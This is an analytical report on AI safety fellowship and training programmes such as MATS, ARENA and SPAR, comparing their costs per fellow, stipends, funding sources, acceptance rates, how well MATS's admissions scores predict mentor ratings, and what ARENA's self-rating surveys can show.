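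In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 to PIBBSS for a summer fellowship, according to Good Ventures. If that cohort had 20 fellows, the number planned for Cape Town, the grants would come to about $84,000 per fellow. This is several times the estimate based on the stipend, so the floors above may be far below the real cost of a place. However, the grants may also have covered other expenses, and PIBBSS may have had other funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)* lists $20,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same year, plus a pledge of $994,000 in matching funds.

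ERA has not published a cost per fellow. Open Philanthropy's *ERA — AI Fellowships (2025)* records a grant of £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. If each programme had 24 fellows, as ERA had in summer 2026, this would be about £39,000 ($49,000) per fellow. The real cost could be lower, because the grant also covers the conference, or higher if ERA had other donors. ERA received £661,720 for its 2023 fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship*.

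ARENA's grants are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 in July 2024. Six months later the programme received £845,790, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025). If each grant paid for one cohort of 30, the cost per participant rose from £8,200 to £28,200. A course lasting about a month is unlikely to have more than tripled in cost so quickly, so the second grant probably paid for several cohorts. If it paid for three, the cost would be £9,400 per participant, but that number of cohorts is a guess. According to *Programs Directory*, a third-party list, ARENA covers travel, accommodation and meals.

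Some donor funding that benefits ARENA and LASR goes to their landlord, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety organisations. Open Philanthropy gave LISA £563,600 for general support. If LISA charges its tenants less than the space costs, even ARENA's complete accounts would understate what donors pay for each participant.

Grant records also help show what the MATS extension costs. Good Ventures funded the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts with $3,382,029 through *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and $2,381,609 through *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), an average of $2.9 million per cohort. It gave another $2.3 million for the winter cohort's extensions alone through *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025), adding about 80% to the average it paid per cohort for the main programme. A donor's budget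 of $40,800 per MATS fellow therefore probably covers not much more than half of the fellow's eventual total cost.

### Cost per hour of a fellow's work

Cost per participant exaggerates the price difference between MATS and AI Safety Camp, because MATS fellows work far more hours. MATS costs $40,800 per fellow, or $85 an hour over the 480 hours of a 12-week programme. AI Safety Camp costs $600 to $3,000 per participant, or $4 to $20 an hour over 150 hours.

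MATS therefore costs 14 to 68 times as much per person as the camp, but only about 4 to 21 times as much per hour, because a MATS fellow works 3.2 times as many hours. Even at the top of the camp's cost range, the two programmes would cost the same per hour only if a MATS fellow worked about 2,000 hours for the same $40,800, which is roughly a year of full-time work.

This comparison slightly favours MATS, because it compares MATS's marginal cost with something close to the camp's fully loaded cost. Using the camp's marginal cost of $800 instead gives about $5 an hour, which makes MATS 16 times as expensive per hour. The result also depends on cohort length. If MATS spent the same $40,800 per fellow on a ten-week cohort, the cost would be $102 an hour.

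Including the extension lowers the hourly cost of MATS. If the extension adds 80% to the cost, as the 2024–25 grants suggest, the average fellow costs about $74,000. If three-quarters of fellows stay for another six months, the average fellow works 1,260 hours, so each hour costs about $58. This estimate is crude because it applies a ratio from old grants to a newer price and ignores other donors. But later hours probably are cheaper, since MATS has already found the fellow and matched them with a mentor.

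Compute accounted for about $25 of the $85 that an hour at MATS cost in summer 2026. The other $60 or so paid for the fellow's time, housing in an expensive city and some support. AI Safety Camp is cheap mainly because it pays for almost none of these. Its organisers budgeted $7,000 a month for each of themselves, or $84,000 a year. That is less than Kairos pays, but the gap is too small to explain a 16-fold difference in cost.

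### Costs that the budgets leave out

Mentors' time is the most obvious omission from the published marginal cost, because MATS does not pay mentors. Their time can be valued roughly at a senior salary. Kairos pays up to $270,000 for its senior roles in the San Francisco Bay Area, or about $135 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, the 12 hours of individual meetings that a MATS fellow can expect are worth $1,620, or 4% of the published marginal cost. Including comments on drafts and time spent on selection might double or triple this figure, but it would still be a small share of the cost.

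The same calculation matters more at SPAR. A mentor who splits two hours a week among three fellows for 13 weeks gives each of them nearly nine hours, worth about $1,170. At ten hours a week, each fellow receives 43 hours, worth $5,850. SPAR's mentors are often junior, so their time probably costs less than this, but their donated hours could still easily be worth more than everything Kairos spends on a fellow. SPAR is cheap for its funders, but its full cost to the field is less clear, especially if supervising takes mentors away from their own research.

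Salary may also understate the cost of an experienced mentor's time. Many funders seem to believe that a researcher's work is worth much more to the field than an employer pays for it. If they are right, an hour of the mentor's time costs more than $135. At $1,000 an hour, the meetings alone would add $12,000 to the cost of a MATS fellow.

Full-time fellows also give up any wages they would otherwise have earned, which programme budgets don't include. An engineer on $200,000 a year who takes 12 weeks of unpaid leave loses about $46,000 of salary. The winter 2027 MATS stipend replaces about $18,000 of that, so the engineer is about $28,000 worse off, before counting free housing and meals. A student who would otherwise have had no summer job loses no wages. Programmes that recruit experienced people therefore impose larger costs on them.

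Most people can keep their jobs while taking part in AI Safety Camp or SPAR, but they give up evenings and weekends. Even at $20 an hour, 150 hours comes to $3,000, the top of the camp's published range. They also supply their own laptop and desk, and pay for any compute beyond what the programme gives them. Remote fellows pay their own rent too, but they would have paid it anyway, so it is not a real cost of the programme. Someone who moves to Berkeley for three months may still be paying for a flat at home while MATS pays for a second place to live. Remote programmes therefore save money on housing rather than shifting the cost to participants.

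### Paid and unpaid participation

Stipends differ more between programmes than the work does. The hourly figures below are based on a 40-hour week at the full-time programmes and 150 hours in total at AI Safety Camp.

| Programme | Stipend | Per hour | Housing as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (from September 2026) | $8,400 a month | $48 | Not listed |
| MATS (winter 2027) | $6,400 a month | $37 | Yes |
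| LASR Labs (January 2027) | £15,000 in total | £29 | Not listed |
| PIBBSS (winter 2026–27) | $3,000 a month | $17 | Yes |
| AI Safety Camp, project lead | $1,500 on request, if funds allow | $10 | No |
| AI Safety Camp, team member | $1,000 on request, if funds allow | $7 | No |

MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter 2023–24 cohort after former fellows, according to MATS, said they would have come for less. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists a stipend of $5,000 a month, which works out at $29 an hour. The winter 2027 stipend reverses most of the cut, at least before adjusting for inflation.

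In a later MATS survey of alumni, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, calls this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people who would do the work unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That seems right, but the other 70% did not say they would have taken part unpaid. The survey also missed people who never applied because they could not afford to live on a stipend for three months. And it is easier for alumni to say they would have worked unpaid once the programme has led to a good job.

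When it has funds, AI Safety Camp offers stipends to participants who say that one would help their work. The organisers also think stipends make participants less likely to leave their projects. The stipends are small, but a full set for the eleventh edition would have added $230,000 to a $70,000 budget.

MATS could in principle do the same. If 30% of its 120 fellows in summer 2026 had declined their $15,000, MATS would have saved $540,000, enough for 13 more fellows at $40,800 each. The saving would probably be smaller, since few people turn down money their colleagues are receiving. Fellows who need the stipend might also feel awkward asking for it. A programme could avoid some of this awkwardness by paying everyone by default and letting them return the money privately.

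### Who gets the money

Most of the large grants in this area come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which has supported MATS, ERA, PIBBSS, ARENA and the office that LASR and ARENA use. It has also given Kairos, which runs SPAR, $50 million for two years. Kairos calls this one of the funder's largest commitments to building up the AI safety field. Besides SPAR, Kairos funds university groups, runs workshops and a residency for people who do not want to be researchers, and is starting an incubator for new organisations. Dividing the $50 million by the number of SPAR fellows would therefore overstate the cost per fellow.

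Salaries are probably a small part of Kairos's spending. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. Even if all 18 earned $200,000 a year, their salaries would total $3.6 million, out of an average of $25 million a year. The rest presumably goes on events, grants to student groups, compute and new projects, but Kairos has not published a breakdown.

MATS is well funded by Coefficient Giving, according to Kidd, and mostly seeks other donations so that it can grow. Donors on Manifund, a website where individuals fund charitable projects, let it take about 11 more fellows.

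AI Safety Camp has often struggled to pay its organisers. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money had funded some of its grants, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the funds. Its operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition, with about 150 participants, as volunteers. The camp has also had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered to match donations for the twelfth edition until the end of March 2026. Thomas-Walters therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that the camp has never held a grant from a major funder.

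The camp's low cost has evidently not been enough to attract steady funding. One organiser said Open Philanthropy had not supported it partly because the funder's grant programmes favour university courses or projects that select highly promising young people, and the camp is neither. The organisers were also unwilling to change their research focus to suit a funder, and the organiser admitted that publicly criticising Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had probably not helped. A grant evaluator had separately told the camp that most of its projects were not very interesting. These are mainly disagreements about what research is worth doing, which a lower cost per participant would not settle.

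In its appeal for the eleventh edition, the camp said that $15,000, plus money left over from earlier years, would pay two organisers $18,000 each. They could then support ten projects without looking for other jobs, which mattered because they thought restarting the camp later would cost more than keeping it going. At MATS, $15,000 would cover about a third of the cost of one additional fellow.

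## Admissions records: how selective the programmes are and what selection predicts

MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. It had 31 fellows, which implies roughly 100 applicants. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5% (MATS, 2026). Over those four years, places grew about fourfold and applicants more than twentyfold. The table gives acceptance rates for four of the eight programmes.

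| Programme and round | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | — | 31 fellows | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | — | — | 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 7% of those who finished |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 offers | 5.5% |
| ARENA 7.0 | About 370 | 29 participants | 7.8% |
| ARENA 8.0 (summer 2026) | 571 | 30 offers or 35 selected | 5.3% or 6.1% |
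| SPAR, autumn 2025 | — | — | 13% to 33%, depending on the number of projects applied to |
| SPAR, latest round (2026) | 6,000 | More than 500 expected | More than 8% |
| ERA | — | — | About 1%, as one applicant recalls |

### What the rates count

ARENA's impact report gives two figures for its summer 2026 round. The summary lists 30 offers, but a later section lists 35 people selected, eight of whom could not attend. The second figure fits the 27 who started. ARENA may have made 30 offers at first and five more when people dropped out. Either way, competition increased from the previous round, with about 200 more applicants for slightly fewer places.

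It is harder to tell whether MATS became more or less selective between 2025 and 2026, because the application counts for the two years probably measure different things. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. If 7% of the 1,454 succeeded, MATS made about 100 offers, and the 4.3% acceptance rate among everyone who started an application implies that nearly 2,400 people did so. In summer 2026, MATS eliminated most applicants after the first or second stage, so the 2,210 probably includes everyone who finished the opening form. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 2,400. On that basis the acceptance rate rose slightly, from 4.3% to about 5.5%, although comparing the 5.5% with the 7% would suggest a fall.

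Kairos reports 6,000 applications to SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, but doesn't specify whether it means people or applications to individual projects. It probably means people. SPAR had more than 400 fellows a round, and 400 out of 2,400 is 17%, which is within the 13% to 33% acceptance rate that SPAR reports for individuals in autumn 2025. If each person had sent four project applications, the 2,400 would have come from only 600 people, and two-thirds of them would have got in, which is well above that range.

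In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR uses these figures to encourage people to apply widely. That is sensible advice, but the gain is smaller than it would be if each decision were independent. A 13% success rate from one or two applications implies a chance of about 9% for each, so four independent applications would succeed at least once 31% of the time, and eight would do so 53% of the time. The gain may be smaller because mentors agree about weaker applicants, or because people who apply to more projects put less work into each application.

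An applicant who blogs as yeedrag applied to five of the eight programmes and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, but not MATS. LASR offered a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's offer. In the five programmes' combined records, this one person appears as five applicants and three acceptances.

The account's figure of about 1% for ERA's acceptance rate is from memory, and the true rate may well be higher. ERA had 24 fellows in summer 2026, so a 1% rate would require at least 2,400 applicants, more than MATS had.

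Application length also affects acceptance rates. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 17.5 to Astra, 9 to SPAR, 4 to LASR (before the final interview) and 3.5 to ERA. MATS says one of its streams sets a research task that takes about 12 hours.

No programme's budget includes the time people spend on long applications. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, mostly on stream applications and tests rather than the general form. If 600 people each spent 18 hours on those steps, the total would be 10,800 hours, about as much as 22 fellows work in a 12-week programme. Applicants can reuse some of this work, because Astra accepts MATS's coding test score and references, and yeedrag copied many answers between forms.

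### Are remote programmes still easier to get into?

SPAR's acceptance rate has roughly halved in six months, from about 17% to a little over 8%. It is now closer to MATS's rate than to SPAR's rate a year ago. Even online projects need mentors, and the number of places at SPAR has grown much more slowly than the number of applicants.

The odds for a strong applicant have probably fallen less than that. Kairos says many of the new applications are lower quality, though the number of good ones has also risen. SPAR still takes more than four times as many people as MATS, and someone willing to join an unpopular project has a better-than-average chance of getting in.

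References are another barrier. MATS, Astra and ERA each ask for two, according to yeedrag. This favours people who have already worked with a researcher. SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't ask for any, but neither do LASR and PIBBSS, which are in person, so the requirement depends more on the programme's policy than on whether it is remote.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed evidence on selection is the MATS analysis, dated 10 May 2026, which covers five cohorts in 31 short reports. It has no named author or publisher, but it almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it draws on MATS's private application records and recommends changes to the autumn 2026 round. An AI model probably did some of the work, since one report mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. In several places the written summary does not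 match its table, and the tables are safer to rely on.

Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. Before winter 2025–26, each stream had reviewed its own. The new process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell short.
2. A language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, MATS combined the scores into one composite. About 600 people advanced.
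3. Applicants chose particular streams, which then ranked the people they wanted.

MATS made offers to about 120 people and put about 63 more on a waiting list. So for every two people with an offer, roughly one more had a mentor willing to take them.

The composite runs from 0 to 4 and has the following formula, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

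Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

For example, someone who scores 3 on everything gets a composite of 3.0 if their research is directly relevant. If it is distant, their research score falls to 1.8 and their composite to 2.4, just below the average for people who reached stage 3. The multiplier counts against a neuroscientist or evolutionary biologist, the kind of applicant PIBBSS looks for. This is reasonable if MATS wants people who can start running experiments in the first week, but it makes MATS less likely to find people who bring methods from other fields.

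MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes into stage 3 for applicants whose composite score was below the cutoff. These routes probably explain why 791 empirical-track applicants reached stage 3 when only about 600 were supposed to advance on their score. They would also complicate any causal study that used the cutoff.

Central review does not seem to have changed the results for women much. In summer 2026, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men passed, according to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. Women did slightly better than men in the previous round and slightly worse in the one before. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The analysis also found that applications with more AI-written text tended to do worse, and it recommends a clearer policy on using AI to apply.

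### What the scores predicted

MATS uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well a score predicts admission. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every successful applicant scored above every unsuccessful one.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. This result is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide which applications the streams would see, and streams could rank only those applicants. Among the 791 people who reached stage 3, the AUC was 0.68.

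The composite still had some predictive value at stage 3. Streams ranked 29% of the applicants whose composite scores were in the top fifth, compared with about 8% of the roughly 260 who reached that stage from the bottom three-fifths. Reviewers may have seen the scores and trusted them, though, which would explain some of the agreement.

A single composite score can't suit every stream. Interpretability streams, which study the internal workings of AI models, gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while AI control streams gave more to software engineering and soft skills.

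All of this concerns whether mentors want an applicant, but funders need to know whether the people mentors choose do good research. The analysis's most striking result on this question is about CodeSignal's coding test. MATS used the same test in three cohorts and compared the scores with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and ratings ranked fellows in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

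| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People with higher test scores were clearly more likely to get in, but among those who got in, mentors did not rate the higher scorers any better. Each cohort is small, so any single correlation could be off by about 0.25. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so a useful positive relationship among fellows is unlikely. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. Some mentors seem to have ignored it already. One applicant, yeedrag, got full marks of 600 and no offer, but knows of people who got in with 480 or 500.

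### Range restriction

These correlations only cover people whom MATS admitted, most of whom had done well on the test. When a group varies little in one characteristic, that characteristic can't explain much of the variation in anything else, which statisticians call range restriction. The correlations therefore don't show that coding ability is irrelevant to research.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the correlation between test scores and research ability is r among all applicants, and let u be the spread of test scores among fellows divided by the spread among applicants. If the programme selects on the test alone, the correlation among fellows is

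r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If applicants' scores follow a bell curve and the programme takes the top 5%, the standard deviation of scores among fellows is about 0.37 times that among all applicants (u = 0.37). A true correlation of 0.5 would make the test an excellent admissions tool, but it would shrink to about 0.21 among the fellows, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a cohort of 70.

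MATS did not select on the test alone, which makes the problem worse. Mentors presumably took applicants with low scores only if something else was impressive, such as a strong paper. Fellows with low scores would then tend to have better research records than fellows with high scores, which could offset the advantage of coding well. The correlation among fellows could therefore be zero or slightly negative even if the test was a good guide to the whole applicant pool.

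The recommendation goes further than the data support. Among people MATS would admit anyway, a higher coding score doesn't indicate a better fellow, so there is little reason to prefer 600 to 540. But the data can't show how someone who scored 200 would have done, because hardly anyone with a score that low became a fellow. A low minimum score might therefore be worth keeping, even if MATS ignored differences above it.

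Anthropic and OpenAI, which run MATS's megastream, gave some stage 3 applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that they had designed independently of MATS's criteria. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and the task results of the 87 people who finished. MATS warns that the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, because here too everyone in the sample had already passed several rounds of selection. Of the 80 people the megastream turned down after the task, 29% still appeared on at least one stream's ranking.

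Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, found that application scores for its fellowship did not predict outcomes. When a reader raised range restriction, the organisers replied that they had admitted most applicants in the spring rounds (about 15 fellows from 22 interviews). Admitting a larger share of applicants reduces range restriction. Scores can fail to predict much even without strict selection, although this fellowship was not a research programme and its cohorts were tiny.

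### How much of a fellow's performance an application can predict

MATS also tried to predict mentors' ratings from everything it had on file, including education, the coding test and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that these features explained 8% of the variance in ratings for winter 2024–25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2025–26. At 0%, they would predict no better than guessing the average for everyone, and at 100% they would predict every rating exactly. The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25%, which is true only for winter 2024–25.

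These percentages are probably too high for the fellows they describe. With only 55 to 67 people in each cohort, a model with many inputs will fit some of the variation by chance. MATS seems to have used five inputs for the first cohort and nine for the others. Replacing those inputs with random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The standard correction reduces MATS's results to about 0%, 23% and 12%. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so the same information might predict rather more across the full range of applicants.

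The ratings are an imperfect measure of performance too. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. A single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, according to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, so mentors mostly record one overall impression. They also rate people they picked themselves, and one mentor may give a 7 where another would give an 8, a difference no application form could predict.

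Mentors' average rating of fellows barely changed as MATS altered its selection process. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.2 out of 10 in summer 2024, 7.3 and 7.2 in the next two cohorts, and 7.5 in winter 2025–26, the first cohort with some central review. MATS infers that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection criteria do. This may be right, but mentors may also have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would keep the average steady. A mentor who mainly wants experiments done well may also give a 9 to someone who has thought little about why AI could be dangerous, so people who believe the field most needs strategic thinkers could accept these ratings and still think the fellows were getting worse.

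It isn't clear whether automated scoring chooses better fellows than human reviewers did. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that a simplified version of the 2026 scoring, applied to earlier cohorts, explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings, compared with about 17% for the reviewers' scores. MATS warns against relying on this result because the test left out much of the new scoring system. Mentors had not yet rated any summer 2026 fellows at the time of the analysis.

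### Selecting people who would succeed anyway

Some application features also predicted who would publish after the programme. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, which are probably too high because MATS tested its models on the same 21 to 87 people it had used to build them. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was a fellow's publication record before MATS.

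A long list of papers by MATS fellows is partly a selection effect, since an admissions team looking for the best researchers has good reason to use publication records. To measure the programme's own effect, an evaluator would need to compare fellows with rejected applicants who had published about as much when they applied.

Of all the reference types, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was most closely associated with selection, and the analysis recommends pointing out such references to reviewers. But having one was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and mostly added little information beyond other features. Applicants with such a reference have usually begun to enter the field, so giving it more weight might select slightly better fellows but fewer whose careers MATS would change.

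About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. At stage 3 the relative gap was smaller, at 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have improved, or the weaker ones may have given up. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, a single round's acceptance rate understates the chance that a persistent applicant eventually gets in.

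### How first impressions of researchers hold up

Mentors' ratings cover a few months. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes an exercise that covers a longer period. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior at the time and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher gave each person two scores out of 10, one for how promising they had seemed at that meeting and one for how promising they seemed at the time of the exercise, often after looking up what they had done since.

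The average score rose by only 0.05, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most scores were between 5 and 8. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible for that range, their correlation would be only about 0.35. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, one had originally seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. The researcher concluded that they were bad at identifying great people from a single early meeting.

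The researcher acknowledged that the original impressions were guesses made in hindsight. Someone who knows how a career turned out will probably remember having expected it, so impressions recorded at the time might have matched the later scores even less well. However, a conversation gives less information than the 15 to 20 hours of tests and written answers that MATS and Astra can require. One person's judgement of 60 acquaintances is also weak evidence about admissions committees.

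Chan wrote the post because people were giving up on AI safety after a single rejection. OpenAI had twice rejected Chan for internships without an interview. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead the evaluations project that became METR, probably missed the usual standard on the coding test for a training course. These stories come only from people who succeeded, so they can't show how often a rejection is a mistake.

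Programmes can also reject applicants through ordinary mistakes. SPAR initially told one applicant, yeedrag, that every project had turned them down. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch. The rejection had resulted from a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and SPAR reversed it. If the mentors had not followed up, the records would have shown an ordinary rejection.

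## Surveys before and after: what the ARENA bootcamp measures

ARENA, the taught course in London, tries to measure what fellows gain by asking them to rate their own skills just before the first day and again on the last. Admissions records can't show this because they end on the day a programme starts. ARENA has published results for the three cohorts that ran between September 2025 and June 2026, with 82 fellows in all.

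### Five weeks of exercises in pairs

ARENA starts with an optional week on neural networks and PyTorch, a software library for building them. In the next week, fellows build a small language model and study interpretability. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and another on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. In the last week they do a short project, and ARENA encourages them to replicate a published paper and, if they have time, extend it (ARENA, 2026).

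A typical day begins with a lecture. Fellows then work through coding exercises in pairs, and each evening they fill in a two-minute form that includes questions about how the pairing went. An algorithm uses the answers to choose later partners. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. Fellows have no research mentor, although staff advise them on their final projects. ARENA pays no stipend.

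ARENA's exercises are free online, and it runs a Slack group for people who study them alone. A determined person can therefore do most of the course without attending, which isn't possible with a MATS fellowship. The benefit of attending ARENA is whatever it adds to self-study.

### The ARENA 8.0 survey and the two before it

All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 answered both surveys, so non-response can't have distorted the results, though they exclude the one person who left early. The skills scale runs from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table compares the averages with those ARENA reported for its sixth and seventh cohorts.

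| Average answer | ARENA 6.0 (September to October 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (January to February 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Skill in reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Skill in evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 7.7 to 8.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
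| Weeks needed to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Enjoyment of the course | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

Every cohort's self-rated skill rose by between 2.4 and 3.6 points in every subject. These gains are much too large to be chance, but the differences between cohorts are probably noise. ARENA doesn't publish how much individual gains varied, but if their standard deviation was 2 points, the average gain of a cohort this size could be off by about 0.8 points in either direction.

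Confidence ratings for particular tasks often rose more. In ARENA 8.0, confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Confidence in finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a specific job, rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

These ratings probably reflect more than fellows' mood on the last day. Fellows enjoyed ARENA 8.0 noticeably less than ARENA 7.0, partly because of a heatwave, bedrooms without air conditioning and a 40-minute commute, but their average gain across the three subjects was 3.1 points, compared with 3.2 for ARENA 7.0. Fellows enjoyed ARENA 6.0 about as much as ARENA 8.0, but gained only 2.6 points.

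The estimate of 9.6 weeks is the sum of the fellows' separate answers for the four taught weeks: 2.6 for fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. It excludes the project, so it should be compared with the four weeks of teaching. By the fellows' own estimates, the course therefore saved them 5.6 weeks.

The total looks more stable across cohorts than its parts do. Between ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, fellows' estimate of how long they would have needed to become equally proficient alone rose from 1.6 weeks to 2.6 for the fundamentals but fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for interpretability, even though ARENA had just added interpretability material. The fall may reflect AI models becoming better tutors. Fellows may also have learned less during the interpretability week, and so needed less time to match it alone, as some reported getting only about halfway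 through the exercises.

### How people recalibrate their self-ratings

A self-rating depends on what a person knows about a subject as well as how good they are at it. Suppose someone rates their interpretability skills at 5 before the course, discovers in the first week how much they had never heard of, and finishes with a rating of 6. The survey records a gain of one point, but if they now think they should have started at 3, the gain on their new scale is three points. Survey researchers call this response shift. It can also make the recorded gain too large, as when someone arrives feeling like an impostor, rates themselves at 3, and then finds that they already knew half the material.

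Some fellows in ARENA 6.0 said they had not known enough at the start to see what they lacked, so ARENA asked later cohorts how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought too low, and only two thought too high. The published gains may therefore be slightly too small for ARENA 6.0 and slightly too large for ARENA 8.0.

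ARENA could correct for some of this by asking fellows on the last day to rate their starting skill again. But people who have just spent five weeks on a course have an obvious reason to remember knowing little before it.

People also seem to interpret the scale differently. ARENA 8.0 had the most applicants and the most doctoral researchers of any cohort so far, yet its fellows rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations at the start than ARENA 7.0's fellows had. ARENA suggests that academics from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. The ARENA 8.0 fellows may also have known less, since only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year, compared with seven in the previous cohort. Self-ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

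The evaluations week gives good reason to doubt that confidence reflects skill. Its final rating, 7.3, was the highest of the three subjects, and its gain was the largest. But fellows also said that its exercises gave them less feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance, and people who are unsure of this are likely to misjudge their own work. The subject may be easier, as the estimate of 1.3 weeks suggests, but fellows may also have rated themselves highly because nobody had pointed out their mistakes.

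A test would resolve much of this. At the end of ARENA 8.0, 16 of the 26 fellows gave themselves full marks for building a simple one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch. ARENA could check that in an afternoon. It already sets applicants a coding test, and giving fellows a similar task in the first and last weeks could show whether those whose self-ratings rose most had improved most.

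Even a good test on the last day wouldn't measure how much fellows retain. Someone who built a PPO agent in the second week of June and never did so again might rate themselves highly on 26 June but forget most of it by Christmas. The surveys also don't show what the same people would have learned from five weeks of something else. Fellows had to pass a coding test and an interview to get in, and most people that keen would have learned something in that time anyway.

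### Why the date of a job offer matters

Fellows in ARENA 8.0 had secured six jobs before the course began, which would give the cohort a placement rate of 23% on its last day. By the same measure, the rate was 15% for ARENA 6.0, which had four offers, and zero for ARENA 7.0, where nobody reported a confirmed job. ARENA does not give the dates of the four offers, but its description of them includes people continuing in safety work they were already doing.

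ARENA 7.0 ranks last among the cohorts by these rates, although its fellows gave the highest ratings for enjoyment, teaching and achieving their goals. The ranking mostly reflects who enrolled. Eight fellows in ARENA 8.0 came from safety work or another fellowship, while ARENA 7.0 had only three AI safety researchers.

The six may still have benefited. A person about to start work on evaluations could well do the job better after a week of practice, and a placement rate would not measure that improvement.

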